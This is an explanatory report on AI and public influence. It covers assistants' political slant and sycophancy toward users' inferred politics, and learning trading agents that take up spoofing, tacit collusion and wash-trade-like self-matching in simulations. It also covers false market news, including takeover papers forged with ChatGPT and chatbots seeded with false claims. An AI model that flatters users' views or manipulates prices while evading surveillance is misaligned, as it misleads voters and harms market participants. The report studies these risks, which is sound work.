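Suppose a voter asks an assistant whether a candidate is honest. The model's training data contains what newspapers, party sites and forums have written about her. In post-training, the company rewards some kinds of answer over others, for instance a balanced summary over a verdict. It may also give the model written instructions to decline, which the user doesn't normally see. The assistant may search the web and use notes from earlier conversations. An outsider who sees only the answer can't tell which stage produced a slant.

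*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested how a short stored note about a user changes which sources a model cites. Six models answered questions about the 2026 midterms 3,000 times, always with the same search results, and only the note varied. When the note said the user preferred a certain publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A note that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media shifted citations to the right. The note about distrust also raised citations of sources that spread misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points. Voters with different stored notes can therefore get different evidence on the same question, and an auditor using a new account would see neither version.

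### Which way assistants lean

Most recent tests find that assistants lean left by default. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, and all scored left of centre, between −0.42 and −1.23 on a scale from −2 to 2. The models shifted right when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and this shift was eight times as large as the one in the opposite direction. It was largest in the models that leaned furthest left by default. A quiz with no information about the asker may therefore partly measure how a model answers someone it takes for a left-leaning researcher.

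*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) calls an answer neutral if people on both sides approve of it about equally. In the study, 7,434 people judged 1,600 answers to questions from Reddit users, and every model except Grok got more approval from liberals than from conservatives. This method is a better guide than quizzes to what users notice, though an answer can be unpopular with one side because it is accurate.

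The direction of a chatbot's political lean also depends on the country. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen placed every chatbot they tested at or to the left of the Danish centre. In Sweden, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that chatbots generally followed explicit instructions to write for or against a position, so a company or a user can override the default.

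In the most detailed election test, *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles before Japan's February 2026 election. When the profiles included no policy views, three of the five models recommended the governing Liberal Democrats most often. If the voter opposed amending the constitution, the models were 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Communist Party, although two other parties also opposed it. Gender and region made a difference of at most 7 points.

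Miyazaki and Hall attribute the advice to the models' sources. Japan's big newspapers block the programs that collect web pages for AI, while the Communist Party puts its newspaper online for free. The models often labelled that newspaper as independent journalism. Their evidence is indirect, because they counted the links the models displayed, and a model may read pages it doesn't link to. Still, models from three rival companies gave the same odd advice, which is hard to explain by one company's politics. The experiment used invented voters, so it doesn't show whether real ones would have followed the advice.

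### Errors about voting

Assistants could also tilt an election by getting the rules wrong. States United, an American election-integrity organisation, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries on routine questions such as registration deadlines. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports no factual errors in 402 answers tested in early 2026. But ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. If the missing names are mostly minor candidates, such omissions help the front-runners. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4% of its answers.

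A test by the company Forum AI gave a much worse result. Nearly 36% of the election answers from four leading chatbots contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Both results can be right, because States United asked how to vote, which has an official answer that a model can look up, while Forum AI asked about the news, where the facts change and sources disagree.

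### State media in the training data

A government can influence an AI assistant through its training text, without contacting the company that makes it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public collection of training text. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of this text.

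They then trained a small open model further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect.

Outsiders can't retrain commercial models, so the researchers asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters compared the two answers in one language, without labels, and found GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the rate was about 50%, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also described governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. This comparison shows only a correlation, and AI graded the answers. The researchers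 have since repeated the main tests on current models and found the same pattern.

This could matter wherever a government controls the press but still has to win elections. Voters who ask about the ruling party in their own language may get a more favorable answer than foreigners asking in another language, and the opposition can't buy equal space in the training data. The effect is probably strongest in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

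Developers can filter such material out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda, which would also exclude sites like those of the Pravda network. But to filter this way, a developer must decide which government's news counts as propaganda.

### Power passes to the supplier

If two parties have equally good AI, their efforts may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI would still have power, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Suppose both parties rent the same model, and it will write fluent arguments for lower taxes but none for closing the border. A party campaigning mainly on closing the border would get less from it than its rival.

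Competition limits AI companies' power over campaigns. The leading models that Chen and colleagues tested were almost equally persuasive, so a party that one supplier turned away could rent another model and lose little persuasiveness. It could also download one. Competition would not help if every supplier refused to let its models argue for the same positions.

Voters are more exposed, because many of them use one assistant and don't compare its answers with another's. If 5 million people vote, one in five asks the same assistant about the race, and its slant moves 2.1% of those from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 42,000 votes. The 2.1% is the gain in stated votes for Harris after a conversation with a chatbot that argued for her. An assistant that slanted its answers without openly arguing would probably move fewer voters, and employees or auditors might expose it.

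People inside Elon Musk's company xAI have already steered its chatbot, Grok, politically at least twice. In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI confirmed that an employee had made the change. That May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed the May change within hours because the answers were absurd, but a slight preference in how an assistant describes two candidates would be much harder to notice.

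### Campaigning for the chatbot's good opinion

In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported by The Standard (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, about two in five voters said they had already received election information in an AI search summary, and one in five planned to use AI to look into a race. Only 1% called AI their most credible source. These figures are self-reported, and voters who planned to use AI may not do so.

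Campaigns have begun trying to influence how chatbots describe candidates. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," Eric Wilson of the Center for Campaign Innovation, a conservative group, told The Atlantic. His group studies how models answer questions about candidates and which sources they cite most. On the left, Run for Something (2026) launched CampSight, which shows candidates how chatbots describe them and their opponents, which sources the chatbots used, and what the candidates might publish to change the answers. By June it had analysed more than 300,000 chatbot conversations.

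The advice is mostly to write better web pages. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study for a Democratic-aligned firm that found chatbots kept returning to Senator Jon Ossoff's issue pages because they were detailed and clearly labelled. Writing such pages is harmless and may help voters, but the same method would also work for a party that published false, well-organised pages. The Japanese Communist Party's open website suggests that the method can extend a party's reach, though it doesn't show whether false pages would do as well.

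It is unclear how much any of this affects elections. The same study estimated that chatbots get about 650,000 political questions a week in the United States, which is few for a country with well over 100 million voters. Tom Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money and came third in California's primary for governor. Run for Something's case study lists unflattering chatbot answers as a contributing factor. But the chatbots often cited Reddit threads, so their answers may only have repeated what Californians already thought of him.

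### What the industry spent on the midterms

AI companies' leaders also paid for ordinary political advertising through super PACs, American committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stricter rules.

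| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his congressional primary even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as its rival spent opposing him. This is only one race, and nobody knows how he would have done without either group's spending.

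Leading the Future's 41 wins are even weaker evidence, because many of the winners had safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future often lost when it took a risk. For example, it spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans supported by AI super PACs lost.

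Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. The group also lost support over the Bores campaign. Brockman dropped a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested.

Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The gift could still support campaigning, because covering a group's other costs can free up other donors' money. Federal records at least show who paid for a super PAC's adverts, but there is no public record of what an AI assistant told a voter.

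### What the companies promise

OpenAI's usage rules, revised in October 2025, forbid using its services for political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic allows political writing but forbids deceiving or targeting voters. Both companies have also published tests of political bias. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. Anthropic scored its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94% for even-handedness, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%.

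Outside measurements only partly support these claims. According to NOTUS, chatbots generally decline when asked outright whom to vote for. In Japan, when a voter's profile contained no policy views, GPT-5 Mini refused 55% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 66%. When the voter gave an opinion, both models usually named a party. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), by a European civil rights group, found that ChatGPT and Gemini gave unreliable voting advice before Hungary's election when researchers gave them the exact positions of each of the five parties.

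OpenAI's estimate is compatible with the finding that nearly all models please liberals more, because the two measure different things. OpenAI looked for faults within a reply, such as the model presenting political opinions as its own. A reply can have none of these faults and still rely on one party's newspaper for its information.

The ban on campaigning also depends on enforcement. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all argued for whatever policy the researchers assigned, so the models did not block attempts to persuade. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok made images on request that fit familiar election conspiracy theories, such as images of officials stuffing ballot boxes.

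## Whether trading agents can manipulate prices

A trader can move a price just by buying or selling. An agent that distorts a price this way profits only if it earns more from the distortion than it spends creating it. Researchers have used simulated markets to test whether agents that learn by trial and error can find profitable ways to do this.

### What it costs to move a price

Price impact is the change in price that an order causes. Buying uses up the cheapest offers in the order book and hints to other traders that the buyer may know something, so the price rises. Traders usually split a large order into small pieces and place them over hours. Studies of many markets have found that the total impact of such an order roughly follows a square-root rule:

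impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the size of a typical day's price move. For a share with a volatility of 2%, the rule gives these impacts.

| Order as a share of the day's volume | Approximate impact |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 2.0% |

The last row is mostly guesswork, because few traders place orders that large. The exact power is also uncertain. In 2005, Almgren and colleagues studied orders from Citigroup's trading desks and estimated a power of about 0.6 for part of the impact, compared with 0.5 for a square root.

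Under this rule, a trader has to trade four times as much to double her impact. Suppose $100 million of a share changes hands each day and she buys $10 million. The price rises by 0.63%, and she pays an average of 0.42% above the starting price. If her sales push the price down by the same rule, she sells at an average of 0.21% above the starting price and loses about $21,000 before fees. A government that wanted to push a rival's stock index down by 2%, when its volatility was 1%, would have to sell about four times the normal daily volume. Spoofing and false news appeal to manipulators because they can move a price without such large trades.

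### When a round trip pays

A round trip is a series of trades that leaves the trader with the same holdings as at the start. Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl (2004) defined price manipulation as a round trip that earns a profit on average purely through its own effect on the price. They showed that if a trade's effect on the price is permanent and the same at all times, it must be proportional to order size to rule out such profits.

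Suppose a share costs $10.00, an order for 100 shares permanently moves the price by 10 cents, and every order fills at the average of the prices before and after it. A trader buys 400 shares in four orders of 100, which raises the price to $10.40 and costs her $4,080. She then sells all 400 in one order. If price impact is proportional to order size, the sale lowers the price by 40 cents, and she receives $4,080 and breaks even. If impact grows with the square root of order size, the sale lowers the price by only 20 cents, and she receives $4,120, a profit of $40.

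The profit implied by the square-root rule shrinks in real markets because part of an order's impact fades once the buying stops. If the price slipped from $10.40 to $10.30 before the trader sold, her profit would be zero. Other traders would also learn to expect the sale. Whether any round trip is profitable depends on how quickly impact fades, which is hard to measure because prices are always moving for other reasons.

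### A learning agent that looked for profitable round trips

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a simulated market in which profitable round trips existed and tested whether an agent could find one by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that are rewarded. The agent had 21 steps in which to trade and had to finish with no shares. Its only inputs were the price, the time and its own holding. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last.

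The researchers compared the agent with a trader who knew the correct formula for price impact but had to estimate the numbers in it from a sample of 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. They took their highest volatility from Microsoft's shares in April 2018. The table shows averages over 1,000 test rounds for the agent and over 100 repeats of the whole procedure for the trader.

| Volatility | Learning agent | Formula, 500 orders | Formula, 5,000 orders |
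|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's level | No clear profit | Loss | Loss |
| About 6 times lower | Small profit | Loss | About break-even |
| About 8 times lower | Small profit | Loss | Larger profit than the agent's |

The agent did better than the formula with the same amount of data because 500 orders were too few to estimate the formula accurately. The formula's true exponent was 0.1, but the estimates were 0.99 at Microsoft's volatility, 0.79 at the middle level and 0.20 at the lowest, and these errors led to bad trades. At Microsoft's volatility, though, even a trader with perfect knowledge of the market earned no statistically clear profit. The agent's average gain there was about one fortieth of the typical variation in its results between rounds. It would have needed roughly 12,000 attempts to show reliably that the gain was more than luck, and by then other traders might have noticed.

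Some design choices made manipulation easier for the agent to find. The researchers chose a power of 0.1 for the impact formula, which favours splitting purchases and selling in one block far more than a square root does. They also calculated the agent's reward in a way that credited it for each purchase. When they reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. In both cases, the rule that it must finish with no shares forced the opposite trade, so the agent may have discovered less by itself than the result suggests.

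### Agents that took up spoofing

In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd reported that an agent rewarded only for profit learned to spoof (place orders only to cancel them) in a simulated stock market without being shown how. When he lowered its reward for spoofing, using a separate program he had trained to recognise it, the agent stopped and still made money, though less than before.

Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García-Arenas studied a learning algorithm that acts as a market maker, continually offering both to buy and to sell. They found that it manipulated the order book more often when it was more willing to hold unsold shares. They tested their conditions for manipulation on Nasdaq data and concluded that an algorithm could learn to do this from real order books.

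Other experiments gave the agent more help. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that a 2016 study included spoofing among the actions its agent could choose, so the agent only had to learn when spoofing was profitable. In a 2020 study, a program that bred and selected trading strategies found one that pushed a price up and then sold to simulated traders who followed trends. That strategy depends on trend followers, but many real traders would bet against a price rise with no news behind it.

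Agents built on language models have behaved differently. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (*TradeGauntlet*, 2026) gave two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, legitimate tasks in a simulated order book. In each of 1,680 12-minute sessions, a model either bought 40 lots as cheaply as it could or acted as a market maker. Surveillance software checked for spoofing-like patterns and for agents that traded with themselves.

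It raised an alert in 15 sessions, always because a market-making agent had traded with itself. For example, an agent offering to sell at one price would place a new order to buy at that price or higher, and the exchange would match the two. This looks like wash trading but was probably a mistake. Sonnet did it in 10 of 30 sessions without controls, and in 2 of 30 when the researchers added a one-sentence reminder about conduct to its instructions.

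The researchers also tested checks that reject suspicious orders before they reach the market. The checks ended the self-trading, but Sonnet completed about 15% less of its ordinary business. The researchers' search programs found order patterns that profited from the price response without breaking the surveillance rules, though most of these patterns lost money overall. A detector trained on similar patterns caught all of them but also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest large market maker. Sonnet declined all 240 requests to design such a pattern.

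These results don't contradict Byrd's, because the models had honest tasks and no training in the market. A language model that a firm trained for months on trading profit alone might behave more like Byrd's agent. The refusals also come from only one model, Sonnet, asked in one way.

Nandi and colleagues also measured how far displayed orders move a price in ABIDES, a separate simulator in which more than 1,000 trading programs react to one another. Orders displayed near the best price moved it by about a quarter of the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) within five seconds. On a share with a one-cent spread, that is about a quarter of a cent, or $2.50 on 1,000 shares. Displaying six times as much moved the price hardly any further. A spoofer in such a market would have to repeat the trick thousands of times to earn much, which would give surveillance software more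 activity to detect.

### Two ways to collude without an agreement

Trading agents could also distort prices by competing less. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a few speculators who each learn privately what an asset is worth and then trade on it. Heavy buying by any of them pushes the price towards the true value and leaves less profit for everyone.

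*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives exact solutions for a simple version of this market with two speculators. The table applies them to a case where both speculators know that a share is worth $1 more than other traders expect, and random orders from uninformed traders typically add up to 1,000 shares.

| What the two speculators do | Shares ordered | Price rise | Profit |
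|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 707 each | 67 cents | $236 each |
| Both hold back | 530 each | 50 cents | $265 each |
| One breaks ranks | 795 and 530 | 63 cents | $298 and $199 |

Both speculators earn more if both hold back, at the expense of the people on the other side of their trades. The price then reflects only half of what the speculators know, instead of two thirds. But a speculator who stops holding back earns an extra $33 at once. The arrangement lasts only if that speculator would later lose more than $33 as a result, or if the speculators never discover that they can gain by stopping.

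Dou and colleagues found both outcomes when they let algorithms trade. They used Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a table of how profitable each order size has been in each situation. It usually picks the most profitable size but sometimes tries a random one, which it does less often over time.

Some algorithms learned to punish sharp price moves. At first they all traded aggressively, which pushed prices close to the true value and cut their profits. In occasional random trials, small orders then earned more after the price had moved only moderately, so the algorithms drifted towards small orders. Whenever the price moved sharply, they went back to aggressive trading for a while. In the example above, each round of renewed competition costs a speculator $29, so the punishment has to last at least two rounds to outweigh the $33 gain.

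This kind of punishment works only if speculators can tell from prices who cheated. In the simple market, cheating moves the price by about 12 cents, while random orders typically move it by 47 cents, so a speculator could not tell cheating from chance. Dou and colleagues found that punishment emerged only where there was little random trading and many investors who ignored news and traded against price moves. With many such investors, speculators can trade on what they know without revealing all of it, and their orders show up more clearly in the price.

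In other cases, the algorithms traded less because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose an algorithm places a large order and loses money because random buyers happened to push the price up. It then rates large orders as unprofitable and stops placing them, so it never learns that they usually make money. A lucky gain misleads it only briefly, because it repeats the order and soon corrects its estimate. If every algorithm makes this mistake, they all trade too little and profits stay high. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and in their model it does not depend on the amount of random trading.

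Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because he takes it to mean a secret agreement, and the researchers report no agreement, communication or intent. His objection is stronger against the learning bias, where no algorithm responds to any other, than against punishment. People who trade with the algorithms lose money in both cases, so regulators might reasonably care about the effect whatever they call it. But they would need to know the cause to choose a remedy, because breaking up a cartel would not help if each algorithm was too cautious.

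### Competition, habits and weak punishment

Other experiments suggest that real collusion may be rarer than high profits imply. Tran and Yu tested directly for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to deviate for a single period, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two markets.

Their Q-learning traders went 86% of the way from competitive trading to a full cartel, but rivals never reacted when a trader deviated, and deviating was profitable. This fits learning bias as the cause. When the researchers cut random trading to a tenth, rivals reacted only weakly and deviating was still profitable. Their market has only speculators, random traders and a market maker, so it lacks the investors that Dou's punishing algorithms relied on. The test therefore limits where punishment can arise but doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong.

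Tran and Yu tested language models as traders without training them. The models earned no more than competitive profits, and none punished a rival unless instructed to. Tran and Yu then trained a very small model by having copies of it trade against one another. Its profits rose to 1.15 times the competitive level, about what a cartel would earn, but it had only learned to order a quantity equal to the number its instructions gave as the asset's value. It placed the same orders when it traded alone.

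The models came closer to collusion when they set prices for goods. GPT-5.2 matched a rival's price cuts and reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. A small model learned to copy its rival's last price after training against one that kept undercutting it. When two copies of this model competed, they kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs, though cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Something similar might happen if competing firms all rented the same model.

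In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) rewarded a market-making agent for the losses of a competing market maker. The agent took much of the business and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. This is weak evidence against collusion, since the reward made the agent hostile and its opponent could not adapt. Two profit-seeking agents that learned together would be a fairer test.

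Agents with more advanced learning methods may also collude less than Q-learning algorithms. Tran and Yu cite research in which pricing agents using neural networks settled closer to the competitive price, and other work in which language models colluded less when they differed from one another.

### From simulated markets to real ones

These simulated markets leave out many things that make manipulation difficult. Tran and Yu's market has no order book and only one asset. The price in TradeGauntlet moves by at most one step every 30 seconds, whereas prices in the Nasdaq data the researchers used were two to four times as volatile over a minute. That data covers five stocks on one day in 2012.

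Agents also get far less practice in real markets. Q-learning algorithms need millions of rounds. An algorithm that traded once a second would complete a million rounds in about 43 trading days, but one trading on a single piece of company news a day would need almost 4,000 years. During that time, its rivals would change their strategies and new firms would enter. A trading firm could train an agent in a simulator instead, but the agent might learn tricks that work only there.

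Simulations can also understate the risk. Most of these experiments used simple algorithms or small models and at most a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and a large trading firm could spend far more. Real markets also contain traders who follow trends or copy one another, whom an agent could exploit.

None of these studies documents an agent that learned to manipulate a real market by itself. In known cases of algorithmic spoofing, people designed the strategy. Michael Coscia hired a programmer to write software that placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second, and an American jury convicted him in 2015. His instructions to the programmer helped to prove his intent, which would be harder to prove if an agent had found the method alone.

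The closest real-world evidence of tacit collusion comes from petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues found that profit margins rose in German towns with two competing stations after both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. A petrol station can see its rival's price at any time, whereas traders on most exchanges don't know who placed an order, so it is much harder for them to detect a rival that stops colluding.

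Fast algorithms can also harm a market without manipulating it. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Aldridge cites research finding that high-speed trading firms did not trigger the crash but worsened it as other traders withdrew their offers.

### What financial authorities have said

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that a trading model might learn that it earns more when markets are under stress, and then act to make stress more likely. The committee added that models might collude or manipulate prices without their managers intending or knowing it. Two months earlier, Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve had described a hypothetical future in which agents told to maximise profit settle on coordinated manipulation and feed bubbles and crashes. Neither the committee nor Barr reported an actual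 case.

Supervisors of individual firms have focused on keeping AI agents under control. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, or take so many steps that nobody can trace a decision. These concerns have become less hypothetical because, as Nandi and colleagues note, brokers have begun to let customers' agents place and cancel orders.

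Dou and colleagues point out that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has allowed Nasdaq to offer a type of order that uses reinforcement learning. In late 2025 *The Agentic Regulator* described the main American financial agencies as still planning and discussing their approach to AI. It also observed that banks usually validate a model once, before using it, which is inadequate for a model that keeps changing.

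In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British authorities for waiting to see what happened, and called for stress tests designed around AI. Such a test could put agents from several competing firms in one simulated market. Most of the collusion experiments instead used copies of one agent or rivals that the researchers had written. The firms would have to give the regulator working copies of their trading systems, which are among their most closely guarded secrets.

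## Whether false information made by AI can move markets

A false report can move a price much further than the fake orders in the simulations did, because it changes what traders believe a share is worth. However, the largest recorded moves came from false reports that did not involve AI.

### The time before a denial

The trader with the forged takeover announcement, which lifted a share from $10.00 to $11.00, has to sell before the company denies the story. Her profit is at most about

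price rise × shares she can sell per minute × minutes until the denial

If she can sell 500 shares a minute without pushing the price down, and the denial comes after ten minutes, she can make $5,000. She has to buy the 5,000 shares beforehand, and investigators look for purchases made just before a false announcement.

A few excited buyers can lift the price of a rarely traded share a long way, but a manipulator then has few people to sell to. Trading programs that react to headlines within seconds will buy before anyone has checked the story, but they will also sell as soon as a denial appears.

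The plausibility of a false claim affects how far the price moves and how long the manipulator has before the claim is disproved. A company can quickly deny a takeover, but it may need weeks to disprove a rumour about hidden losses. *Edison explains*, an investment research firm's guide to AI-made misinformation, quotes the business researchers Betty Liu and Austin Moss as finding that writers of fake news are less likely to target firms with more robust accounting information (Shah). That fits the role of plausibility, since good accounts let traders check a claim for themselves.

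### Minutes that cost billions

In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The World Economic Forum (2025), citing Reuters, reports that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. That was about 1% of the index, which recovered within minutes after the report was denied.

In May 2023, a picture probably made with AI appeared to show an explosion at the Pentagon. An account posing as Bloomberg News shared it, as did the Russian state broadcaster RT. The S&P 500 briefly fell by 0.3%, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*. That was about a third as much as it fell in 2013. Fortune (2023) reported that nobody knew who had made the picture or why.

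The largest case began on 7 April 2025, when American shares were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs and somebody misread an interview with his economic adviser Kevin Hassett. An account with about 700 followers posted that Trump was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs for every country except China. PolitiFact found that "Walter Bloomberg", an account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated the claim two minutes later. CNBC and Reuters then carried the story, and the White House denied it.

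As a false report of a Trump tariff pause spread, share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Dow Jones data reported by Michigan Public (2025). Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes an 8% swing over about half an hour. Market Index's *How a false X post triggered a brief trillion dollar rally* (2025) attributes the rally to funds and other large investors buying in a thin market. The report was also very plausible. Two days later Trump announced almost exactly that pause, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%.

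This rumour involved no AI, and it moved prices far more than the Pentagon picture did. The comparison is not a fair test of AI, because traders in April 2025 were desperate for good news, as NDTV reported, and a tariff pause would have affected almost every large company. But it suggests that the subject and timing of a false report matter more than how it was made.

Traders also relied heavily on the apparent source. The 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's real account, and in January 2024 others used the US Securities and Exchange Commission's account to announce falsely that the agency had approved Bitcoin funds. Bitcoin's price jumped and then fell back. AI can write a headline or make an image of an explosion, but it doesn't supply an account that traders already trust.

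### Mistakes and forecasts

AI has also moved a price by accident. The Motley Fool, an investment site, published an AI-written article that wrongly said the insurance technology company Roadzen had missed analysts' revenue forecasts by more than 50%. Quartz's *This insurance company's stock tumbled after an AI-generated article reported inaccurate data* reports that the shares fell 10.2%. Roadzen had just published its results, so part of the fall may have been a reaction to the real figures. Still, a manipulator who planted a similar error in news coverage of a small company would have a good chance of moving its price.

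Some stories that move markets make no claim that can be denied at the time. In February 2026 Citrini Research published a 7,000-word scenario, dated June 2028, in which AI replaced office workers and set off a financial crisis. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points. Was a Viral AI Report to Blame?*, reports that shares in the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9% when markets reopened, and adds that uncertainty over trade policy also played a role. Citrini labelled the scenario hypothetical, so it was neither a false report nor, on this evidence, manipulation. However, a manipulator could publish a similar scenario, and a prediction about 2028 can't be refuted until then, whereas the White House could refute the tariff story with one statement.

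### Forgeries with ChatGPT

The best-documented attempt to manipulate a share price with AI failed before it reached the market. Christopher Woolcott, a London investor, bought a stake in Touchstone Exploration, a small oil and gas company, then faked a £154 million takeover bid at twice its share price. According to *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, he forged the takeover documents with ChatGPT, invented several identities and met Touchstone's chief executive at a London hotel under a false name. He could have made up to £70,000.

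Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Market Abuse* (2026) reports that Touchstone found errors in the papers and no trace of the lawyers supposedly working on the bid. Touchstone never announced the offer, so Woolcott had no inflated price to sell at. Investigators traced the phone numbers of three supposed dealmakers to one handset and used trading records to narrow down the suspects. In November 2026 a court gave Woolcott a suspended two-year prison sentence.

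In 2012, a suspicious takeover bid moved a company's share price without the use of AI. The Australian department store chain David Jones felt obliged to disclose a $1.65 billion offer from a firm with no record of past deals. David Jones's shares rose by about 15%, then fell by 10% when the bidder withdrew, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Suspect Takeover Bids* (2026). The company's announcement made the offer look more credible than the bidder could have made it look alone.

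British takeover rules can help a forger in the same way. A company that has received an approach must announce it if rumours spread or its share price moves unusually. A forger can send a fake bid, leak it to the press and let the company publish the news. Mondaq's *UK Public M&A Monthly Activity Update* (2026) summarises an FCA warning that fake approaches to very small listed companies are increasing. AI makes the paperwork easier to produce, but Woolcott still had to bluff his way through a meeting and a check on his lawyers.

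In a scheme alleged in China, manipulators did not need a trusted account because they used chatbots as the source. *莫让AI成为操纵市场的工具!*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, describes groups of accounts that falsely claimed listed companies owned shares in the AI firm DeepSeek. Chatbots repeated the claims, and the accounts spread screenshots of the answers, which looked more authoritative than the original posts. The organisers sold once prices had risen. Several companies had to publish denials. The commentary relies on what investors traced and gives no figures for prices or profits, so it is better evidence of the method than of its effect.

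Other people publish false market news without trading. Xinhua's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026) reports that police in Sichuan punished a man for an AI-written article of about 3,000 characters that invented changes to share-trading rules and taxes. Police concluded that he wanted income from the traffic. He had no shares to sell, so he had no reason to care when a denial came. GMT8 Press' *CSRC* (2026) reports that the Chinese securities regulator counted 19 cases involving false information in 2025, but that count is not limited to AI.

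### Fake endorsements of real shares

In a pump-and-dump scheme, fraudsters buy a cheap share, persuade other people to buy it and sell to them at the higher price. A deepfake of a trusted person can help them persuade buyers. In April 2024 India's National Stock Exchange warned investors about fake videos in which its chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan, appeared to recommend shares. In January 2024 American regulators had warned that fraudsters could use a fake video of a chief executive announcing false news to move a company's share price.

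Such a video doesn't have to fool the whole market. If 200 people each put $1,000 into a share that normally trades $50,000 a day, they buy four days' worth of normal trading. Under the square-root rule for price impact, the same $200,000 would move the price of a share that trades $100 million a day by less than a tenth of a percent. Fraudsters can also recruit victims into private chat groups, where they may never see a public denial.

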